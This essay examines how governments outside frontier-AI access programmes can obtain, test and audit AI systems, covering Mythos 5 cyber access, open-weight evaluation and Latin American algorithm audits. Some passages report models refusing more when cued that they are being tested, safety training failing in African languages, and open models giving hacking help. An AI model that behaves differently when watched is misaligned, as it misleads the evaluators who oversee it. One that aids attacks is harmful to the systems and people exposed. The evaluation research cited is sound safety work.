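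*Defence* means using the model to find and fix flaws in one's own systems, and access for this purpose widened most. In August Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Customers get the findings but cannot query the model, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes as much safer than direct access. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of direct access, for which security teams can apply. By December vetted defenders and life scientists could use Mythos 5.2 for $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview in April.

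*Evaluation* means examining the model itself, and far fewer bodies could do that. The American testing centre and Britain's institute had both tested Fable 5's safeguards. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA got access to Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after the offer and five months after the first talks. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA still had no access to it.

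The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI law, while ENISA is a cybersecurity agency without that role. The office had met Anthropic regularly since August 2025 without getting preview access, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*. In the spring, a Commission spokesman warned that the office would, if necessary, obtain Mythos using the enforcement powers it was due to gain in August. The threat may have helped ENISA, although Anthropic's offer came two months before those powers took effect.

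Private evaluators also took on a larger role. In September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists an investment of at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That is a large sum compared with the £66 million a year Britain spends on its institute. The evaluators will work at the invitation of the company they examine.

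*Ordinary use* requires being able to open an account, which depends on where the user lives. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, people who opened Claude saw a notice that it was not available in their region, until the digital ministry announced in late September 2026 that Claude and its programming interface had arrived. The ministry mentioned official outreach to Anthropic, but *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that neither side explained what had changed. Many Congolese had already been using Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

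So the country already had Claude users, but its officials had no regular way to test what those users saw. The programming interface matters as much as the website because evaluators need it to send a model hundreds of test questions automatically. Since late October, businesses across the continent have also been able to get Claude through Cassava Technologies, an African company that resells it on Amazon's cloud service. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes rules in force since 12 November that exclude people and businesses in unsupported regions, such as China, and foreign companies that they control.

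### What an outsider could learn, and when

Suppose a country outside the programme has a computer emergency team, which warns others about attacks and flaws, and a finance ministry that runs a tax system and a payment network.

| Date in 2026 | What the ministry or the emergency team could learn or do |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Read that major operating systems and browsers had unknown flaws, with examples that their makers had already fixed |
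| From April | Install each further fix once the software's maker released it |
| 2 June | Read that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, without a list of the products affected |
| 9 to 12 June, and from 1 July | Use Fable 5, with most cybersecurity work blocked |
| 21 August | Scan its own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, as a paying business customer |
| 6 October | Apply for direct access |

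The ministry heard the general warning on the same day as everyone else, but to act it needed to know which of its own systems were at risk. It could learn this only one product at a time, as makers released fixes. It could first use the model on its own code 136 days after the announcement, while Anthropic's partners had already had access for several weeks before April.

Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, shows how much such an office could do. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) informed Thai readers of the August changes only four days after Anthropic announced them. But a bank in Bangkok can't use a bulletin about a new product to decide which of its servers to repair first.

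Much of the software used by a ministry in this position probably came from Microsoft, Cisco and other companies in the programme. Even without access to Mythos, the ministry could usefully have asked each supplier in April whether it was using the model, how quickly it would send out fixes, and whether the ministry's older versions would get them. A competent procurement officer could have written those questions without AI expertise.

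### The argument over the restriction

The case for restricting Mythos rests on the fact that much of the world uses the same software. When a partner repairs a flaw in Linux or a web browser, a hospital in Lusaka benefits as much as a bank in New York, if it installs the update. General release in April would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, before most of those repairs existed. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that reasoning at once in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, so it was asking for a delay rather than a permanent monopoly.

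The argument is weaker for software that only one country uses. No partner in California will examine Zambia's land registry or a payment app in a local language. Attackers also learn of a flaw when its fix is published, so offices that update slowly may be in more danger for a while afterward.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and could weaken Europe's technological sovereignty. Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency, which both spies on foreign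 networks and protects American ones, was already using Mythos in May. Governments without access had reason to wonder whether every flaw Mythos found would be reported to the people who could fix it.

Anthropic's restriction and Washington's order should also be judged separately. The order took Mythos 5 away from defenders while attackers were presumably still working, and for two weeks not even American partners had it. If the purpose was to give defenders time, the order used up some of that time. The April restriction is much easier to defend, but its main weakness was that nobody represented the countries left out. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might take over such projects in the medium term. Such a body could at least have told national emergency teams in advance that an important fix was coming, without giving any of them the model.

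### Which excluded states could have used it

The EU is the clearest case of an access gap. It had a specialist agency, a regulator with legal powers from August, and extensive written information from Anthropic about the model's risks, but it didn't have the model. Singapore looks similar, if the Financial Times was right to leave it off its list, since its AI safety institute led two of the International Network's exercises. Both could have used Mythos for defence within weeks of getting it, and probably could have tested it too.

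Kenya's position was more mixed. Four people who had written fraud tasks and analysed records of hacking attempts could have learned a lot from a few weeks working on Mythos with a British or Singaporean team. They could hardly have tested it alone, because testing a model this good at breaking into computers requires a well-built sandbox and people to watch the model. Even Britain's institute has let agents misbehave on the open internet.

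In most poorer countries, a shortage of skilled staff would soon have limited the use of Mythos for defence. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. Its first 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each. Those partners own enormous amounts of code, so a ministry would find fewer. If it found 50, and each took a skilled person three days to confirm and repair, the work would take 150 working days, and the office may have only two such people, both with other duties. Suppliers would also own much of the code, so the ministry would have to persuade them to repair it.

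A lack of skill does not justify excluding such a country, because some forms of access require much less skill. Scan results with suggested repairs are easier to use than the model itself, and advance notice of an important fix is easier still. In early September, Congolese officials needed something simpler, permission to open an account.

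## Open-weight models as a way to test without permission

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, run it and test it without asking the developer. Nobody can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic could with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. This makes open-weight models attractive to governments that get little access to closed models, which developers run on their own servers or those of chosen partners.

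### What a downloaded model allows

A developer can change a hosted model between two tests or retire it. If the health ministry tests its nurses' assistant in March and again in September, it may not know whether a different result comes from its own changes or the developer's. A downloaded copy stays the same. Britain's AI Security Institute lists this stability and private hosting among the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* With private hosting, the ministry could test the assistant on real patients' questions without sending them abroad.

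A fixed model also makes careful comparisons easier. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four open models with harmful requests in English and several Indian languages, changing only a cue about whether the model was in real use or under test. In all 24 combinations of model and language, the models refused more often when the cue indicated a test. In Kannada, one model's refusal rate rose from 64 to 89 per cent. A ministry's test may therefore make a model look safer than it is in real use if the model can tell it is being tested.

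Local researchers can also retrain an open model. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a set of about 2,000 safe and unsafe prompts in each of ten African languages and paid three native speakers to label each prompt. They then trained small models to recognise harmful requests, and these performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

Finally, the weights let researchers look inside a model as it reads a prompt. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. At each stage of its calculations, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over safe ones. The difference, r_en, is the direction in which harmful English prompts push the model, and earlier research links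 it to refusal. They calculated the same difference for each African language, r_af, and measured how much of the English signal it kept:

retained share = 100 × (r_en · r_af) / (r_en · r_en)

On this scale, 100 per cent means that harmful prompts in the African language push the model along the English direction as far as English prompts do, and 0 means that they don't push it that way at all. Nearly every pair of language and model scored below 10 per cent. Swahili reached 27 per cent in a Llama model but −7 per cent in a Mistral one. The models seem to lose much of their English safety training when the language changes. Oppong and colleagues examined internal signals rather than answers, and only in models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the result is a warning and does not prove that larger models would comply. They could not have examined those signals through an ordinary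 programming interface.

### The price of a Swahili test

Suppose the team of five from the earlier example wants to know how a leading open-weight model handles harmful requests in Swahili. Azime and colleagues' test set has 982 Swahili prompts. If the team runs each one three times to see how often the model changes its answer, it will have 2,946 answers.

The cheapest way to get them is to pay a company that hosts the model. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that a 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $46. At about 1,000 tokens per question and answer, the Swahili test needs some 3 million tokens, which would cost $1.40 at the same rate. Short questions may cost more per token than a long run that keeps rereading the same text, but even at ten times the rate the test would cost $14. The team would still have to trust the host to run the right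 version, and it could not look inside the model.

Running a private copy of the largest models is much more expensive. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it fills 1.4 terabytes, which takes eighteen Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Leaving room for working memory probably takes three machines with eight chips each. According to an essay from Brookings, an American think tank, $1,000 a month bought African data scientists about two hours a day on one A100, or roughly $17 an hour. That figure is from 2025 or earlier and looks high, so it is best treated as an upper estimate.

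| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted GLM-5.2 | 3 million tokens at ten times the rate above | $14 |
| Private copy of Kimi K3 | 24 chips for ten hours at $17 an hour each | $4,080 |
| Grading | Three native speakers, three minutes per answer, $20 an hour | $8,840 (442 hours) |
| Setting up, analysis and writing | One person for four weeks at $20 an hour | $3,200 (160 hours) |

The staff costs are hypothetical, but staff time is clearly the larger expense. At the same rate, five full-time staff would cost about $200,000 a year. One test would take about 6 per cent of their annual working time, so testing four models a quarter would take nearly all of it. The team could save time by having an AI judge grade most answers, but the judge might miss unsafe ones, as happened in the Network's Japanese tests.

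The team would also need to check whether the model understands Swahili at all. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but it was mostly failing to write the language. Of its refusals, 96 per cent were of low quality, and it was helpful on only about a quarter of harmless requests. The harmless half of the AfriGuard prompts guards against mistaking this kind of failure for safety, provided graders record whether an answer makes sense as well as whether it is safe.

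Small models cost far less to run privately. A model with eight billion parameters fits on a single chip, so a university can afford to inspect its internals. But the models that are easiest to study in depth are also the least like frontier models.

### How close open models are to the frontier

AISI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The short tasks are the stronger evidence, because AISI had fewer simulated networks to test on.

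Other measurements roughly agree. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap on its general index at four months for early 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's newer cyber index. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, so a ministry has good reason to keep some of its own questions secret.

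These averages cannot predict when open models will match a sudden advance. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Frontier models have since advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

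A country without access to closed models can use an open one to roughly estimate the minimum that closed ones can do. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, as the British minister told Parliament, then open models' lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.6 times as long. A regulator that finds a worrying ability in an open model can assume that leading closed models have it too, at least before safeguards are applied, but it learns little about them if it finds none.

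Safeguards don't transfer in the same way, because each developer builds its own. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models with 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Two open families, Qwen and Mistral, gave unsafe answers nearly half the time. Llama 4, also open, gave safe answers 79 per cent of the time, while the closed GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 21 per cent of the time. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), by researchers at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, found that the closed GPT-4o mini had the widest safety gap between English and Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, also closed, was the most consistent across languages. A ministry that uses a closed assistant therefore has to test that assistant. Practice on open models would still help, because the ministry could reuse its prompts, grading rules and trained graders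 when testing the closed model through its public interface.

### Two views of open access

The essay from Brookings, written in early 2025, doubts that open access, which it defines to include paid access through a programming interface as well as published weights, is enough for Africans to take part in AI safety work. Developers alone decide what to share and with whom, and some that once championed openness, including OpenAI and Mistral, have retreated from it. Governments can also restrict exports, as the United States did in January 2025 with a rule that required licences for the weights of the most advanced models and exempted 18 allies, none of them African. That rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it within months, but the order against Fable 5 later showed that the concern was reasonable. Such orders do not affect weights that are already published,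 but the next version may not be published.

The essay also argues that computing hardware is scarce. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, 1 per cent had their own specialised chips on site and 4 per cent paid for them in the cloud. The other 95 per cent relied on ordinary laptops or restricted free services. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa also average 87 blackouts a year. These are serious obstacles to training models, but they matter less for a ministry that wants to run a few thousand prompts on a rented service, as the Swahili example suggests. Brookings recommends that African researchers form networks and specialise in tests that others neglect, such as multilingual ones, so that developers have a reason to offer them access.

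The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, is more optimistic. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel's second thematic brief, published in November 2026, describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, adapting open models, or building new ones. The panel thinks countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented computing and carefully chosen local data. Data gets the least investment, although countries can reuse it the most.

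The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports that users can bypass safeguards more easily in some languages with little training text, and that countries can check this themselves using test sets made with native speakers. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) adds that the UN panel wants governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. Even among the OECD's mostly rich members, 83 per cent have bodies responsible for AI in government, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment.

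The brief is better on how to benefit from AI than on how to oversee it. The panel suggests that countries that adapt open models can avoid many of AI's risks, but this is true only of systems the government chooses itself. Nurses, banks and fraudsters will still use whatever frontier models they can reach. A ministry that retrains an open model also becomes responsible for its safeguards and has no developer to call when they fail.

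### Weights that nobody can recall

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. This protects testers from being cut off, but it also protects attackers. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. GLM-5.2 may have little of this training to undo. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit evaluator.

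The danger is greater for countries that are slow to repair their systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A large bank might have staff on duty to limit the damage, while a tax office with two technicians may take weeks to recover. Coping with misuse generally takes emergency teams, backups, working hospitals and trusted ways to warn the public, and poor countries have less of each. A developer that judges a release by how well the United States or Britain would cope will underestimate the harm elsewhere, and the countries most exposed have no part in the decision.

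*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers release more capable models openly only after showing that doing so is safe. Evaluators in importing countries would again need permission to examine the restricted models, but restricting only the most dangerous ones would still allow most local testing.

Defenders of open weights reply that criminals and spies misuse closed models too. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The example weakens the claim that keeping weights private prevents serious misuse. However, Anthropic could see the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service, and nobody could have seen it if the attackers had run a private copy of the model. How much this monitoring protects a poor country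 depends on whether anyone warns that country about what the developer finds.

### Who is using the weights

Open weights help only those with the staff and computers to use them. American and British government testers have both. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, assessed a Chinese company's model, GLM-5.2, and Britain's AISI has a research team whose work depends on access to weights.

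The clearest examples in importing countries come from universities. Oppong and colleagues, who studied the inner workings of models, include researchers at Makerere University in Uganda, Bayero University in Nigeria and the universities of Ghana and Pretoria, as well as in Europe and the United States. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) shows how such work could help a government buyer. It tested five open models on questions about India's digital identity, payment and document systems and published each model's score. Two models scored 100 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 14B scored only 20. Every score is a multiple of 20, which suggests the test had very few questions, so a buyer should treat the ranking as provisional.

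There is less evidence of use by public bodies. In the International Network's multilingual exercise, Kenya's team graded answers from two open-weight models, but Singapore ran the models. At the United Nations' *High-Level Strategic Roundtable on Open-Source AI Models* (2026), Morocco argued that open-source AI lets states understand, audit and adapt the technology. Morocco's digital ministry has since announced speech tools with Mistral that recognise Arabic dialects, which is adaptation rather than auditing.

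Better evidence would be a case in which a ministry's or regulator's own staff tested a named model and a purchase or rule changed as a result. A government without such staff could start by hiring a university laboratory that already knows how to run the models and having an official work alongside it.

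## Audits of public-sector AI in Latin America and other regions

Many governments used automated systems to rank patients, job seekers and welfare applicants well before their staff began using chatbots. Most of these systems are predictive, turning records about a person into a score. They have little in common technically with frontier models, but auditors have spent about ten years trying to examine them in countries with few specialists. A ministry that wants to audit a frontier model will meet many of the same obstacles.

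*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. In Latin America alone, researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms. The Eticas Foundation, which published the audit count in July 2026, is the non-profit arm of Eticas, a company that audits algorithms for paying clients.

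### What the count includes

Galdon Clavell and Magaard define an audit as a structured, independent examination of the training data, behaviour or effects of a specific system that is in use or nearly so, with documented findings. The auditors may work for someone with a stake in the system, such as its funder, or on their own. Journalism, advocacy and ratings of whole countries don't count.

| Work they list | Number | Status under their rule |
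|---|---|---|
| Published audits of a hospital system in Brazil and two government systems in Argentina | 3 | Audits |
| Published academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India | 3 | Audits, though of commercial products |
| Eticas audits in Latin America that the clients never released | 2 | Audits, but unpublished |
| Reviews of projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with GIZ, the German development agency | 13 | Assessments, lighter than an audit |
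| Reviews by GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory | More than 12 | Assessments, published as summaries |
| Studies of welfare systems in Colombia and India from documents or payment records | 2 | Analyses from outside |
| Amnesty International's attempt in the Indian state of Telangana | 1 | Unfinished |

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's strictest count, roughly ten to fifteen, is hard to reproduce. The list contains six published audits, but counting every assessment separately would take the total past 35. Galdon Clavell and Magaard probably counted each group of assessments as one item or left some groups out.

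Even allowing for imprecise counts, published audits of public-sector AI are rare in Latin America. Under the strict rule, there are three for 234 documented systems, and there must be other systems that nobody has documented. However, some of the 234 may no longer be running, and the count would miss any unpublished audits that ministries conduct of their own software. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

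### Robot Laura

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition is likely to worsen. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. It uses the last five sets of vital signs, along with details such as age, sex and ward, to estimate the patient's risk of dying in hospital. Each hospital's doctors choose the risk score that triggers an alarm.

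The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to governments in the region, commissioned Eticas to audit Laura, and the company behind the system agreed to take part. According to IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021), the auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed data protection, and analysed 2,874 patient records from 2020. The developer supplied the records, which all came from one hospital in southern Brazil.

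Laura predicted death for 31.2 per cent of men, of whom 17.4 per cent died, and for 26.2 per cent of women, of whom 12.3 per cent died. It missed only 5 to 6 per cent of deaths, but missing so few meant raising frequent false alarms. The auditors' main finding was that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39. They advised hospitals to warn staff about this, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeat the advice.

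The figures support that warning only weakly:

| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Patients | Alarms | Alarms followed by death | Deaths without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 143 | 28 | 19 | 1 |
| Women | 217 | 28 | 11 | 1 |

Laura missed 8.3 per cent of deaths among the young women and 5 per cent among the young men, but each figure represents one missed death. Among patients aged 40 to 59 it missed four of 52 women's deaths and two of 60 men's, which is slightly more evidence, but still very little. A larger share of the alarms for young women were false, with 39 per cent correct against 68 per cent for young men. The auditors also took this as a sign that Laura underestimated young women's risk. But Laura raised an alarm for 12.9 per cent of the young women, and 5.5 per cent died, so if anything it overestimated their risk.

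Even the false alarms are hard to interpret. If an alarm brings a nurse in time to save a patient, the alarm is recorded as false because the patient survived.

Other findings are better supported. Hospital staff did not know how Laura's accuracy varied between groups of patients. The system also identified patients by bed number, which made it fairly easy to work out who they were. IDB later wrote that the results had informed the company's team about possible improvements, but it did not name any that the team had made.

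### A model that scored 3.9 million children

The second Eticas audit covered a national child-welfare system in the Southern Cone, the southernmost part of South America. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit in 2019, and the auditors got broad access to data under a confidentiality agreement. The model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Each month, child-welfare offices in pilot municipalities receive a priority list, with alerts for the children in the top 5 per cent of estimated risk.

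The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family, although officials presented the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers tried five possible targets and kept the one the model predicted best. Many abused children never reach such a programme, so the model steers caseworkers towards children who resemble the agency's past cases.

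The developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later separated than to one who was not. This measure does not depend on how rare separation is, so it is a poor guide to how many alerts are wrong. Only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, and the model detected 73 per cent of them at the threshold for alerts. Out of 10,000 children, about 30 would be separated and 500 would get an alert. The alerts would include 22 of the 30 and miss eight. The other 478 alerts would be for children who would not be separated. Some of their families may well need help, but a caseworker who has heard that the model is 94 per cent accurate would misjudge what an alert, or the lack of one, means.

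The auditors also found that the model scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of training. Indigenous children got higher scores than others, even though the developers had excluded indigenous status from the variables. Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Higher scores for a group don't prove an error, because the group may be in more danger. Checking this would require data on harm that the state never recorded.

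Eticas delivered its report in March 2020 and recommended, among other things, that caseworkers be told the 73 per cent figure rather than the 0.94. The institutions that commissioned the report never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone adopted the recommendations, and they assume the system is still running. They name neither the country nor the institution, so outsiders can't check their account.

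### Job matching

In another unnamed engagement in Latin America, Eticas spent 2020 and 2021 auditing a national system that matches job seekers to vacancies. The auditors had the platform's registration and matching records for 2018 to 2020, covering more than 25,000 people, and examined bias, accountability and whether anyone could explain the matches. The client did not release this report either. Galdon Clavell and Magaard promise anonymised findings but give only the audit's scope, so the findings are not public.

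A similar audit in Europe was published. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports on an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, which cooperated throughout, and a European Union research programme funded the work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list a forthcoming audit of public employment by Galdon Clavell and Usman Gohar with a nearly identical title, so Eticas probably carried out both audits. If it did, a lack of skill cannot explain why only one was published. The terms of each commission are a more likely reason.

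### Refused access in Telangana

Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who qualifies for subsidised food, pensions and housing. It links government databases, including those for vehicles, land and electricity use, and covers the state's 30 million residents. Because officials spell names and record addresses differently across databases, the software estimates how likely it is that two records describe the same person. If the state sets the threshold for a match too low, the software merges the records of different people. Maher Bee lost her subsidised grain because the system wrongly recorded her family as owning a car, according to an Al Jazeera investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

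Amnesty International (2024) tried for a year to audit the system and failed. Independent researchers had asked the state for the code and data under India's right-to-information law. The authority replied that the private supplier, Posidex Technologies, "had rights" over them. The law allows disclosure of trade secrets when the public interest is great enough, but the authority did not consider whether it was. A reporter on the investigation wrote in an essay for the Pulitzer Center that files never arrived, even after an appeal authority ordered an official to hand them over.

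Amnesty then tried to test the underlying software without the state's cooperation. Samagra Vedika was based on EntityMatch, a general product sold by Posidex. Amnesty planned to run EntityMatch on invented family records that included known duplicates, and measure how often it merged the wrong people. Amnesty had at least learned from its information requests how the state structured its data, which helped in designing the records. But the software cost too much, and Posidex did not reply when Amnesty wrote to it about the findings.

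The courts were more effective than the auditors, but their effect was limited. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court told Telangana to check in person more than 1.9 million ration cards it had cancelled on the basis of a computer algorithm, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that over 15,000 people were wrongly denied food. A senior state official, Jayesh Ranjan, defended the system as more transparent than the in-person checks it replaced, which he said had led to corruption. The state later used the system for new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, and rights groups have kept asking for an audit.

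Two Argentine cases show other ways around a refusal of access. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires used a published method to reconstruct a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in the province of Salta, and found that its training data was contaminated. In the city of Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups went to court over a facial recognition system that the police could legally use only to find fugitives. Experts working under a court order found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a court ruled the system unconstitutional in 2022. In this case, where a judge compelled access, the examination led to a remedy more clearly than in any of the other cases.

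### What carries over to frontier models

Access is an even bigger problem with frontier models. Amnesty observed that nearly all successful audits by outsiders involved software that the public agency had built or owned, and a frontier model nearly always belongs to a foreign company. The health ministry with the nurses' assistant should therefore include the right to audit and to publish the results in the purchase contract, since it will have less leverage after signing.

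A high average score for the assistant would be as uninformative for the ministry as the 0.94 was for caseworkers. The ministry needs to know how often nurses get a dangerous answer, and in which languages.

The method itself is harder to reuse. Auditors could compare Laura's predictions with deaths, but a nurse's question has no single recorded outcome to check the answer against, so people have to judge the answers, as the Kenyan graders did.

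The closest precedent is one of the 13 GIZ assessments that Eticas carried out between 2022 and 2026. It covered a service that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, using a language model that draws its answers from selected documents. The builders checked answers against prepared questions and had people review sensitive topics, but they had no structured defence against hidden instructions in the text the model reads and no plan for AI incidents. The assessors also asked who would be responsible for bad advice when several organisations supply the data, the model and the service. A ministry's auditors could look for these product faults without the developer's model weights.

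### Whether money or knowledge is missing

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue from this record that the shortage of audits is at root a funding problem. In every system they examined, small teams on modest budgets found important faults, so neither difficulty nor cost can explain the shortage. A development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to fund each audit as a one-off, and no law required the audits. Project teams that fixed their faults gained no certificate and no advantage in bidding for contracts. On this view, auditing capacity grows when there is funded demand for it, much as American securities law in the 1930s created a profession of financial auditors. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want lenders and donors to make independent evaluation a condition of their money.

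Eticas, the company behind the thesis, sells audits and would gain if it were accepted. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, as the paper discloses. But the unpublished reports are evidence regardless of these interests, because skilled people had finished the work and the clients still kept it private.

India has excellent engineers and good tests for its own languages, yet global rankings of AI models leave those tests out. *AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* attributes this partly to a lack of the commercial pressure that paying customers in rich countries can apply. Grants can also start local projects. In 2023 the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) approved a grant for a Colombian platform to detect bias in algorithms, with a total project cost of $174,560, according to the IDB's *QuantilAI*.

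Several facts count against the thesis. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint" later in the same paper, because a landslide warning is useless if no one can carry it to the village. Derechos Digitales' *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes Latin American agencies with fragmented databases and incompatible computer systems, which paying for an audit would not fix. The audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite as proof of feasibility relied on a specialist firm that had done several hundred audits. These audits show that a funder can hire expertise for a project, but not that the ministry keeps any of it afterwards.

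Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, but fewer than 5 per cent of those covered did so. The city has no shortage of auditors, so the problem was weak enforcement. In Britain, ministers have refused to make independent testing of frontier models compulsory, yet a 2024 government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance there. Wealthy customers who choose to pay can evidently create a market for AI assurance without a legal duty.

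The Laura audit also shows why knowledge matters after the money has been spent. Someone who can read the published tables can see that the warning about young women rested on one death. A hospital without such a person would pass the warning on to its nurses.

The absorptive-capacity view doesn't deny that money matters. Cohen and Levinthal found that firms spend more on research when outside knowledge is worth having, which is itself a point about demand. The two views differ in what they predict when demand arrives:

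| Event | If demand is what is missing | If prior knowledge is what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A lender requires audits in ten countries | Local auditors appear in most of them within a few years | Foreign firms do the work, except where universities and agencies already had skills |
| An agency receives a critical audit | It makes changes if the funder insists | It makes the right changes only if its own staff understand the audit |
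| A country has skilled researchers but no requirement | Few audits | Many audits |

Only the last row has much evidence so far, and India fits the demand view. For the first row, a lender could apply the same requirement in countries with different starting levels and compare the quality of local audits after three or four years. GIZ could start smaller by checking whether any project team has since used its free assessment guide without Eticas. On present evidence, lack of demand better explains why so few audits exist, while lack of knowledge may better explain why finished audits change so little.

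### Dangerous models and dangerous uses

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, an African policy research organisation, argues that the international safety agenda focuses on the wrong kind of risk for much of the world. She separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system among particular people. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and welfare systems that offer no appeal. She says a model can pass every safety test in the country that built it and still cause harm elsewhere, because the courts, regulators and newspapers that help get disclosed problems remedied may be weak or missing. She cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into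 "insecticides".

In a piece for the Global Center on AI Governance, Brian Gillo makes a related argument about benchmarks. He imagines a Kenyan farmer whom a credit model rates high risk because the family land has no formal title. The loan officer, who knows the farmer's repayment history, overrules the score. Gillo wants governments to demand evidence from comparable places before they buy an AI system, including whether it improved its users' decisions. Tests of that kind would treat the officer's decision as useful data.

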